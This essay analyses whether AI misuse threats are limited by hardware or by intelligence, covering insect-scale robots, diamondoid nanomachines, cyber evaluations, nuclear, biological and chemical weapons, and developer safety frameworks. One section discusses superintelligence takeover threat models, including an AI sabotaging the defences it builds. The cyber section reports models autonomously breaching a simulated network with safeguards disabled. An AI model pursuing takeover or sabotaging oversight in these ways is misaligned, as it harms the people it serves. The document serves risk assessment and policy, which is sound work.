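Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken with time. For example, an AI could invent a quicker kind of experiment or help build an instrument that collects the missing data. He treats only physical laws as absolute. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than many people imagine because the other factors will increasingly limit progress.

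He also suggests how to recognise a field where intelligence is the scarce factor. In biology, he notes, a small number of people make many of the major discoveries, often on modest budgets, and many discoveries could have come years earlier. He gives the example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

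Insect-scale robots partly fit this description. The wing hinge that let MIT's robot fly for 1,000 seconds used the same plastic film as its predecessor, and Lu and colleagues' battery-powered robot used a known ceramic. Somebody could probably have built both years earlier. Better AI might therefore find more such improvements soon, even if batteries improve slowly. This is a reason to expect flight times to rise unevenly, with some large gains coming from existing materials.

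Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more sceptical of sudden change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, whose profound effects took decades to spread. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing quickly.

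Self-driving cars are one of the main examples for those who argue that greater intelligence would not remove the limits. In a presentation published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that the cars took decades because the technology had to learn from use. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses two reasons why this learning is slow: developers have to wait for failures in real conditions, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the bugs.

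Some of these limits constrain misuse less than others. A company that wants to sell a robot must satisfy customers, insurers and regulators, while someone who intends harm may ignore all three. A crash that kills a passenger can halt a car programme, but crashing a 1 g robot wastes only time and parts. Slow adoption by institutions therefore protects only weakly against misuse. The time needed to make and test parts protects better because it also delays people who ignore the rules.

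Factories could eventually become less of a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that make more robots, with little human labour. They note that solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper per watt after 1976 as production grew, and think general-purpose robots could follow a similar path. But they expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. An industrial explosion would make the insect-sized drones in *AI 2027* much more plausible, but the prospect of one is little evidence of what a small group could build with a language model before then.

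### The dispute over "diamondoid bacteria"

People had already debated whether intelligence alone could produce a tiny machine, though the machines in question were much smaller than any insect. Since about 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, has used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for one weapon that such an AI might build. He means microbe-sized machines that copy themselves and are made of a very stiff, diamond-like material. He presents them as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so he doesn't claim that it would choose to build them.

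The idea builds on the work of Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed factories with moving parts the size of molecules. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build one. They planned first to show that a tool could place carbon atoms on diamond, then to make complex structures, then to run many tools at once, and finally to build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and have commercial factories by 2030.

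Most of their work was theoretical. In one study, they simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small has to hold the atoms by bonding with them chemically, then break the bond at the right moment to release them. The simulation showed that the carbon pair could reach a lower energy by coming away with the tool than by staying on the surface. With a germanium tip, the pair stayed in place in only one of five simulated attempts, and with a silicon tip it never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time.

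Only an experiment could settle which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team. It gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is so hard to image atom by atom that the team couldn't have told whether the tool had worked. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but the project never placed a carbon atom on diamond. The collaboration gradually ended in the early 2010s.

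The project's failure is weak evidence that such machines are impossible, since the project had less money than its researchers wanted and only one team doing experiments. It is better evidence of how such projects fail, because years of calculations about the best tool tip turned out to depend on whether anyone could see the surface. An AI that had read all the theory might have made the same mistake, although a very good one might have asked an experimenter first.

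Critics raise broader objections based on chemistry. Tiny metal parts corrode quickly. Parts in a dry interior tend to stick together, and the reactions that build diamond need a vacuum and chemicals that would destroy most biological molecules. Controlled chemical reactions generally need flexible molecules, like the enzymes in living cells, and at room temperature these shake too much for a rigid arm to aim them precisely. Critics conclude that a machine that solved all these problems would be much like an ordinary cell, with few of the advantages that make diamondoid machines frightening.

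Defenders reply that critics consider changing only one feature at a time, and that a design that changed several at once might avoid the problems, for example by using electricity instead of energy-carrying molecules. They also point out that the simulated carbon-placing tools look nothing like enzymes. These replies show that the objections are not a proof, but nobody has yet offered a complete design that overcomes all the objections.

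The two sides disagree most about whether a superintelligence could succeed without repeated trials. Critics accept that a skilled engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, since other people have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has tested the components of a diamondoid machine, and computers can't simulate large molecular systems exactly. Good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and still be wrong.

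Yudkowsky answers that the same style of argument would have failed in 2008, when people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, an AI system much less capable than a superintelligence, later learned to do so for most proteins. He adds that a designer doesn't have to predict how every possible molecule behaves, because it can choose the few that are easiest to predict.

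AlphaFold succeeded despite earlier scepticism, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures measured experimentally over decades, and no comparable data exist for diamondoid machines. Yudkowsky's point about choosing predictable parts is stronger. Engineers do this all the time, and a designer who understood a few basic components very well could treat them as known blocks when planning something larger. Another defender doubts that the AI would need to experiment first, and argues that even if it did, it could build the experiments into its plan, which might not take a laboratory or a long series of trials. Such a plan would answer the critics if one exists, but the defender gives no example.

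Insect-scale robots are much closer to reality than diamondoid machines, because engineers have already built and measured every major part. An AI designer could start from those measurements, but it would also have less room for a completely unexpected design, because a new wing must still work with an actuator and a battery whose performance is known.

### A better method than any we examine

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that even if diamondoid machines and insect-sized drones both turned out to be impractical, that would be little comfort if a hostile superintelligence existed. He was commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a repost of Buterin's essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators. Buterin had argued that people could defend themselves against each of the tools that the scenario gives its AI, including biotechnology, hacking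 and persuasion. Demski replied that the AI's real method is "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". He added that in the scenario the AIs would also be building the defences, so they could build them badly.

Cody Albert, another commenter, similarly argued that asking forecasters to name the method a superintelligence would use requires them to think like one, which they can't do.

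A superintelligence might use some other method, which is a strong objection to anyone who studies one weapon and concludes that a superintelligence would be harmless. A feasibility study can still change the overall estimate, though usually by less than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor gives insect-sized drones a 10% chance of working and all other methods together a 50% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Ruling out the drones lowers it to 50%. The drop should be larger if the drones failed for a reason that also affects the other methods, such as the time experiments take.

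Some participants in the diamondoid dispute said that Yudkowsky's example was only an illustration, so refuting it changed nothing. Others replied that people usually choose their clearest example, so its failure should lower confidence in the theory at least a little. The second view seems right, because ten failed examples would clearly cast doubt on the theory, and each must contribute some of that doubt.

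Demski's objection also counts against forecasts of particular weapons. If a superintelligence would choose something better than any plan we can think of, it probably wouldn't choose insect-sized drones, which people have been thinking about since at least the 1970s. Someone who accepts the objection has reason to shift some of their fear from these drones to superintelligence in general.

Kokotajlo grants that a rival with a trustworthy superintelligence could defeat any particular strategy, including a biological one, by preparing carefully. He doubts that such a rival would exist in time. He thinks even a six-month lead might be decisive, because the stronger AI could find a strategy that the defenders had missed. Tom Davidson replied that a takeover would have to wait years for physical infrastructure, so defenders could tolerate being six months behind. Davidson treats the time needed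 to build things as a protection, but it would also slow the building of defences.

The objection is much weaker when applied to human misuse of near-term models. A person planning misuse can use only methods that they already know or that a model can suggest and explain, and evaluators can give the same model to skilled testers to see what it suggests. The person also has a limited budget and can buy only certain parts, so evaluators can check many of the plausible options. They will miss some, and a model might propose a combination that no evaluator considered, but the gap between the planner and the evaluator is much smaller than the gap between a superintelligence and a human.

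### Reaching the same end with other parts

Evaluators could easily overlook a different machine that does the same job. An hour-long hover by a bee-sized robot can be hardware-limited even if every practical purpose behind it is achievable with other machines. For example, someone who only needs to fly a small camera through a building for 20 minutes could do so without the missing microbattery by using a drone like the first Black Hornet.

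An attacker could use a larger drone instead of an insect-scale robot. This makes the hardware limit less reassuring, but it also weakens the claim that AI makes the threat possible. If the larger drone is already on sale, an attacker doesn't need AI to build one. Any uplift must come from something else, such as software that lets the drone navigate by itself. The threat model then concerns a different machine with different limits, and evidence about insect-scale robots is of little use in assessing it.

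Live insects are a more unusual substitute. A cyborg insect carries electronics, sometimes with electrodes that influence its movement. The insect supplies the wings, muscles, balance and energy, which robot builders find hardest to provide. The electronics need only enough power for sensors, a radio and weak electrical pulses.

In *Living IoT* (2019), Vikram Iyer and colleagues at the University of Washington showed how much battery energy a device saves when an insect carries it. They put a 102 mg package on bumblebees, including a 70 mg rechargeable battery that could run the sensors for about seven hours. The bees flew freely, and the package uploaded its data when they returned to the hive. A robot with the combined mass of bee and package, using energy at a bumblebee's rate, would fly for less than three minutes on a 70 mg battery that stored as much energy per gram as Lu and colleagues'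 cell.

Steering an insect is much harder than having it carry a sensor. In 2009, Hirotaka Sato, Michel Maharbiz and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported radio control of large beetles in free flight. Electrical pulses to the brain started and stopped the wings, and pulses to flight muscles on one side made the beetle turn. The equipment weighed about 1.3 g, so it needed a beetle weighing several grams. In 2015, Sato and colleagues varied how sharply a beetle turned by stimulating a small steering muscle.

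Bees can carry much less. In 2025, a team led by Zhao Jieliang at the Beijing Institute of Technology reported a 74 mg controller for bees. According to press accounts, the bees obeyed its commands about nine times out of ten, but the controller still drew its power through a wire because a suitable battery weighed about 600 mg. A bee can't lift that much. Using a live insect had reduced the battery problem, since only the controller needed a battery, but hadn't solved it.

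Work on walking cyborg insects is further along. In 2025, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published a method for using a robotic arm to fit a cockroach with electrodes and a controller in 68 seconds. That spring, Singapore sent ten of the university's cyborg cockroaches to Myanmar to help search for earthquake survivors. Hissing cockroaches are large, easy to breed and able to carry several grams, so energy and manufacture are not great obstacles.

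Flying cyborgs have other limits. Insects tire, get used to repeated stimulation and differ from one another, so a signal that turns one beetle sharply may barely affect the next. Published flight experiments have mostly shown that an insect can take off or turn on command, a much simpler task than flying to a chosen place outdoors. An insect also keeps its own reflexes, which help it stay upright but may conflict with the commands.

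These are largely problems of neuroscience and control, where a more capable AI might help a good deal. Using an insect instead of an airframe therefore makes progress depend partly on knowledge rather than on batteries and actuators. But progress would still require many experiments on live animals, which an AI can't speed up just by thinking faster.

### When experts called flight impossible

Critics of any claim about hardware limits can point to many earlier ones that proved wrong. Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, wrote in 1901 that a useful flying machine for even one person would require "some new metal or some new force". The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with a petrol engine and a frame made mainly of wood and cloth.

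Newcomb's reasoning rested partly on scale. Doubling every length of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He concluded that a machine large enough for a person would be at a serious disadvantage compared with a small one. His arithmetic was right, but his conclusion depends on both machines flying at about the same speed. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying 41% faster. If its drag stays the same fraction of its weight, it needs 41% more power per kilogram, which requires a better engine but no new force.

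Engines suitable for powered flight existed by 1903. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had one with more than four times the power of the Wrights' at a similar weight, but his piloted aircraft crashed twice that autumn. The Wrights succeeded with a weaker engine because they had worked out how to control an aircraft and how to make efficient wings and propellers. Powered flight was therefore largely intelligence-limited by the end of 1903, although a leading scientist had recently said it needed a new material or source of power.

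The story that science once proved that bumblebees can't fly has a similar origin. In *Le vol des insectes* (1934), the French zoologist Antoine Magnan wrote that he and the mathematician André Sainte-Laguë had applied the laws of air resistance to insects and found their flight impossible. Magnan knew that insects fly. The calculation showed a flaw in their theory, which treated an insect's wings like an aeroplane's fixed wings.

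A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. A 188 mg bumblebee has a wing area of about 1 cm². If it glided at 3 metres per second with its wings still, and they had the lift coefficient of an ordinary wing (about 1), they would support only 30% of its weight. But a bee beats its wings about 150 times a second, so even when it hovers they move through the air at an effective speed of nearly 5 metres per second, which raises the figure to about 76%. Much of the rest comes from a whirl of air along the front edge of each wing, which keeps the lift high at angles where a fixed wing would stall. Charles Ellington and colleagues at Cambridge described this whirl in hawkmoths in 1996.

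Both mistakes came from treating one design as the only possible one. In their arguments, Newcomb held the speed fixed and Magnan and Sainte-Laguë held the wings fixed, so neither found a physical bound. The minimum power to hover is a more reliable limit because it follows from the momentum of the air, whatever the shape of the wings. Estimates of how long a small robot can fly are less reliable because they also depend on assumptions about its parts and what it does in the air.

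The assumption most like Newcomb's may be that a bee-sized robot must make its whole flight on one battery charge. A robot that could land and recharge from sunlight would not have to. At a bumblebee's rate of energy use, a 188 mg robot would draw about 105 mW in flight. A 1 cm² solar cell that converted a fifth of full sunlight into electricity would supply 20 mW, so each minute of flight would require a little over five minutes of charging. Ignoring the cell's weight and any charging losses, the robot could fly for almost an hour in total during six hours of full sun, in flights of two or three minutes each. Nobody has built such a robot at that mass, and it would still need better actuators and electronics, but it would not need a battery that could power an hour of continuous flight, which seems far off.

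## Expert assessments: what binds other weapon classes

Nobody can responsibly build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon as a test, so judgements about what AI would add rely mainly on expert opinion and the history of weapons programmes. Cyberattacks are easier to study because evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack requires skill, a computer and an internet connection. Anyone can buy or rent the equipment, so a shortage of parts or factories almost never stops an attack. Cyberattacks are therefore the closest to purely intelligence-limited of all the classes that misuse assessments usually cover.

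The clearest measurement comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The builders had left a weak route for models to find in an earlier simulation, but they left none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that a security firm helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

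| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models faced the same network, so the difference in results comes from the models and how long they ran. GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July, and AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve attacks only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. But the attacks on this one network show much less about Astra's chances on others.

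The test conditions also favoured the models in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no login details.

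The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill, since more time or better prompts could only reveal more of it. But the result does not set a minimum for real attacks, because an alert security team might have stopped the attacks in this test.

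Even so, progress has been very fast. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

Tests on real software and hardware show a similar improvement and also a limit. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category, Elite. If they failed for lack of skill, a later model may well succeed.

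Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies are fixing vulnerabilities at a much higher rate, but that by November experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting them. The head of the NCSC expected that rise within months. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports another NCSC official's argument that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

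The delay could have several causes. Attackers may not yet have access to the best models without safeguards, defenders may be fixing the weaknesses in time, victims may not have noticed the attacks, or some people who could attack may not want to. The tests therefore measure one requirement, the ability to break in, very well, but provide little evidence on whether that requirement is what now holds attackers back.

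### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a hardware-limited threat. Even with a perfect design, most governments and armed groups could not build a nuclear weapon because they lack fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction. Producing this material requires very large and expensive industrial facilities.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a review for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, note that the basic science of nuclear weapons is simple and well documented in open literature, though important design details remain classified. Much of the necessary information has therefore long been available, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in *Risk Analysis*, attributes this to the international system of controls. Political choice must also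 explain some of it, since several countries with advanced nuclear industries have decided not to build weapons. But for a small group that wants a nuclear weapon, fissile material is clearly the main obstacle.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, reaches the same conclusion. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which summarises workshops held with the Vienna Center in 2025, concludes that the main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. This makes it hard to name any purely nuclear knowledge that an AI model should withhold. The Forum suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on the models.

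The experts whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected AI to help with simulation and some manufacturing if users had good data, but doubted that it would help much with the most specialised parts. AI could therefore save time for a state that already has the production facilities, but would do little for a group without them.

AI could also affect the controls on hardware. Nuclear material is protected by guards and barriers, but also by computer security and by outsiders not knowing how a site works. The Frontier Model Forum thinks AI could weaken these last two protections, though it describes this finding as preliminary. So even when a weapon is hardware-limited, some of the measures that keep the hardware out of reach can be intelligence-limited.

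For states, the contest between hiding a nuclear programme and detecting it may matter more. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* argues that the spread of nuclear weapons will increasingly depend on whether those hiding programmes or those trying to detect them innovate faster. AI could help either side, so its net effect is hard to predict. The need for a large industrial plant has been such a useful constraint partly because it gives inspectors something to look for.

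None of these assessments is an experiment, and the Forum's workshops avoided weapons design because so much of the information is classified. The material constraint is better supported than the forecasts about AI, because it follows from physics and eighty years of experience. An unknown and much easier method could still exist, as in Bostrom's imagined history, but a language model that explains the known methods better would not remove the need for material.

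### The dispute over biological skill

Biological weapons are harder to classify because much of the relevant equipment is also used in medicine and agriculture. Making them involves fewer physical obstacles than making nuclear weapons, so it depends more on skill. Experts disagree about how much of that skill an AI system can provide.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". People who find this persuasive emphasize troubleshooting. Unlike a manual, a model can answer a question about what has just gone wrong, much as an experienced colleague would. This worry is reasonable because language models score highly on virology troubleshooting questions. However, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report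 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds substantial uncertainty about how much such help raises the real risk, given the practical barriers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2026). She points out that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons. In her view, these warnings overrate written information and underrate the know-how people acquire by working together.

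She argues that a novice can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong. Even perfect advice is only words, so the user still has to develop the manual skills and adapt the method to local equipment and conditions. Some know-how belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Other know-how lies in how an organisation divides its work and learns from mistakes. Covert programmes are especially bad at building this shared knowledge, because secrecy stops people from talking to each other.

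In her main example, a Soviet institute designed a weapon and sent detailed written methods to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to succeed. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the method to the new site took three years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

This is strong evidence that documents alone were not enough, even for a state with trained staff and a factory. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the visiting designers must have passed on some of their knowledge by talking, and a good enough model might supply that part without a visit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists working side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but says that the rest stays in people's manual skills and in teams and organisations. The dispute therefore depends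 on how large each part is, which nobody has measured for a weapons programme.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that novices in the 2025 laboratory trial often received wrong advice, which suggests that better models could close some of the gap. However, the trial tested individuals on separate tasks in a ready-equipped laboratory, so it can't test a claim about teams and whole programmes.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also criticises assessments that look only at the earliest part of the work, because every later stage needs different skills and a failure at any one can ruin the project. This argument is stronger if AI helps with only one stage than if it helps with all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has six stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, so that the whole project succeeds 1.6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the total rises only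 to 2.8%. If it raises the chance at every stage to 70%, the total rises to 11.8%, more than seven times the original figure.

So modest help at every stage could matter much more than excellent help at one stage, which may change little. Earlier technologies that people expected to spread these skills, such as gene editing, mostly improved particular tasks. A general-purpose model can offer advice at every stage, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on past false alarms. But the advice may not raise the chance of success at each stage. The stages are also not independent, because a weak organisation will do badly at many of them.

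The dispute also shows that skill is hard to classify as either a hardware limit or an intelligence limit. Skill is a kind of knowledge, but if nobody can pass it on in words, lacking it limits a project much as lacking a machine would.

### Chemical weapons and the Vienna survey

Making chemical weapons is more predictable than making biological ones because it doesn't depend on keeping organisms alive. Bajema and Zarka identify the remaining barriers as access to controlled chemicals in quantity, industrial equipment, safe handling and practical skill. Many of the methods are old and already effective, so a proliferator has little reason to look for new ones. Better knowledge helps less if a lack of knowledge wasn't what stopped most people. Chemical weapons therefore seem closer than biological ones to the hardware-limited end of the range, though they need much less industrial plant than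 nuclear weapons.

The review concludes that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It bases this on a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Most core questions received 29 to 53 responses on biological weapons, 20 to 42 on nuclear weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

These assessments are informed opinions about how much AI would help, not measurements. Bajema and Zarka chose people who advise governments because they considered much of the existing literature speculative. That was sensible, but such people often read the same reports and attend the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations. The review also dates from September 2025, before the models that attacked Zero Energy existed.

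For biological weapons, the review expects AI to give the greatest uplift to state programmes and to people who have scientific training but lack specialist knowledge. Complete novices lack too many other things to benefit as much, while an advanced programme already has experts. A trial on novices could therefore miss the people whom AI would help most.

Respondents expected the greatest near-term effects in planning and disinformation, neither of which requires making a weapon. This fits the distinction between hardware-limited and intelligence-limited threats, since AI helps most where the product is information.

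An attack requires intent as well as capability. The review warns that assessments often assume someone will use a new capability, though few non-state groups have acted on an interest in biological weapons. Groups that want to cause harm usually have conventional means that are easier to obtain and control. Evidence that AI has removed a technical barrier is therefore not enough to show that attacks will become more common.

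### How a class can move

The classes form a range and, insect-scale robots apart, the evidence is best where hardware matters least.

| Class | What mainly binds it | Place in the range | Main evidence | What could move it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Skill, then the defenders' response | Mostly intelligence-limited | Repeated tests on simulated networks and real software | Better defences; limits on access to models |
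| Biological weapons | Practical skill, teamwork and integration | Disputed | Past programmes, expert opinion and trials of harmless tasks | Better coaching; laboratory robots |
| Chemical weapons | Materials, equipment, safe handling and skill | More hardware-limited | Expert opinion | Automation; changes in controls |
| Insect-scale robots | Batteries, actuators and specialised manufacture | Depends on the flight required | Measured prototypes | New parts; cheaper manufacture |
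| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material and industrial plant | Mostly hardware-limited | Physics, history and expert opinion | New industrial methods; changes in detection |

Molecular nanotechnology would lie beyond nuclear weapons, since nobody has yet made its basic parts.

A weapon class can become more intelligence-limited when machines take over physical work. Bajema and Zarka suggest that robots combined with AI could eventually perform hands-on tasks, which would turn some manual skill into software that people can copy. They also note that today's automated laboratories create new kinds of tacit knowledge, because somebody has to learn to run the machines. The change may therefore be slower than one would expect from watching a demonstration of a laboratory robot.

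Movement the other way can bring a project closer to success. Suppose a project lacks both expertise and a controlled material, and AI then supplies the expertise. The project is now purely hardware-limited, which is easy to misread as reassuring even though only one obstacle is left. An assessor should therefore record every constraint that has disappeared as well as the one that still binds.

### The case for physical chokepoints

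If a harmful project depends on a scarce material, a specialised machine or a service with few suppliers, governments can monitor access to it. This has a major advantage over restricting AI models because it still works if someone removes a model's safeguards or a much better model appears, as long as the project still needs the same input. Monitoring the input also leaves most people free to use the models for legitimate work.

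Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says export controls can force a covert programme to buy from several sources, and the purchases may not work well together. The programme then needs more experiments and expertise to make them fit, so the controls can worsen a shortage of skill even when they don't stop the purchases. She also recommends inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because the threat of one can disrupt a secret programme. She wants governments to watch what working scientists can actually do with AI before they regulate it.

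Chokepoints protect less well against powerful actors, because a state can often make what a small group would have to buy. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis of nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly can't stop a state programme this way and have to deter it instead.

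The approach also depends on harmful projects being slow and visible. Authorities have a chance to notice and intervene when a project takes months and needs unusual purchases. They would have little to watch if a harmful process became cheap and quick and used only ordinary supplies. This kind of control works very well for nuclear material but less well for biological equipment, because the equipment has many legitimate users.

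The computers that run the best models are almost the only physical chokepoint for cyberattacks, so controls have to restrict access to the models. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users and continues to monitor them. Such limits may not be effective for long, because other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and a later evaluation found a smaller gap. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in cyber skill. If they do, restricting access will have given defenders months to fix their systems.

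## Criteria for misuse threat models

AI developers and governments can't test for every threat, so they have to choose which ones to test for. Several have published their criteria. Most of these start from what an AI model can do, and few cover what its user would still be unable to build.

### How current documents choose threats

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The policies all include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards.

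OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules for choosing threats. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can test for abilities that closely follow the potential for harm.
- Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer serious injuries, or the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
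- Net new: the same actor couldn't cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

None of the five criteria addresses physical constraints. Assessors could count the lack of an adequate battery against plausibility, but OpenAI doesn't tell them to check for this. Hardware can also distort the "net new" criterion. A robot that nobody can build meets it easily, because existing tools can't produce one. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline, so if ordinary battery research made an hour-long flight possible in 2027, the flight would look new even if AI had contributed nothing.

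OpenAI is replacing these rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with laws in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document is the clearest of all about hardware. It states that anyone trying to make a nuclear weapon faces "significant physical barriers", such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. This helps explain why OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against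 biological and chemical threats, but the company doesn't turn the reasoning into a rule for other threats.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names a binding constraint for one threat, new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can stand in for the "scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing them. Another threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. This could apply to insect-scale robots, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report, which must explain how it chose its threat models. The policy doesn't specify the criteria for that choice, so they could include a physical constraint. Anthropic (2026) still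 listed this version of the policy as current on 2 December.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets a threshold at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. During this analysis, an assessor could reject a path that depends on a part nobody can make. However, the threshold describes only the model's contribution, so a reader can't tell from it what else the path requires.

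US government guidance comes closest to asking for a physical constraint. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warns that harming the public often takes a chain of tasks and that a model helps with only some of them. It adds that other tasks may require physical infrastructure, and that controls on physical materials may affect the risk much more than the model does. This is good advice, but developers don't have to follow it. The document is a draft from an institute within NIST, the US standards agency, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the guidelines as voluntary.

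The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement in *AI Act Documents*, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter starts from a fixed list. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
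- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Nuclear threats are on the list regardless of how hard it is to get fissile material. A physical constraint can still affect the next step, in which the company estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk.

In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies that sign the code accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk. A limit set by physics might sometimes rule out a risk this way, but a limit set by current components couldn't do so for long.

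### Finding the costly steps in a cyberattack

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes a more detailed method for assessing AI-enabled cyberattacks. Researchers put together a set of representative attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large collection of incidents from Google's security teams. They then asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks. The researchers focus their evaluations on the costly phases because these are the bottlenecks, where help from AI could matter most.

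Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 for one phase and $10,000 for another. A model that makes the $10,000 phase free saves 10% of the total, while one that halves the cost of the $60,000 phase saves 30%. An evaluator who tested only the $10,000 phase would see a large effect that made little difference to attackers.

The same method could work for physical threats if assessors also recorded what the money buys, because AI can directly replace some of an engineer's time but not a laser cutter. They would also have to ask about missing parts separately, because a part that nobody can make has no price and could easily be left out of the estimate.

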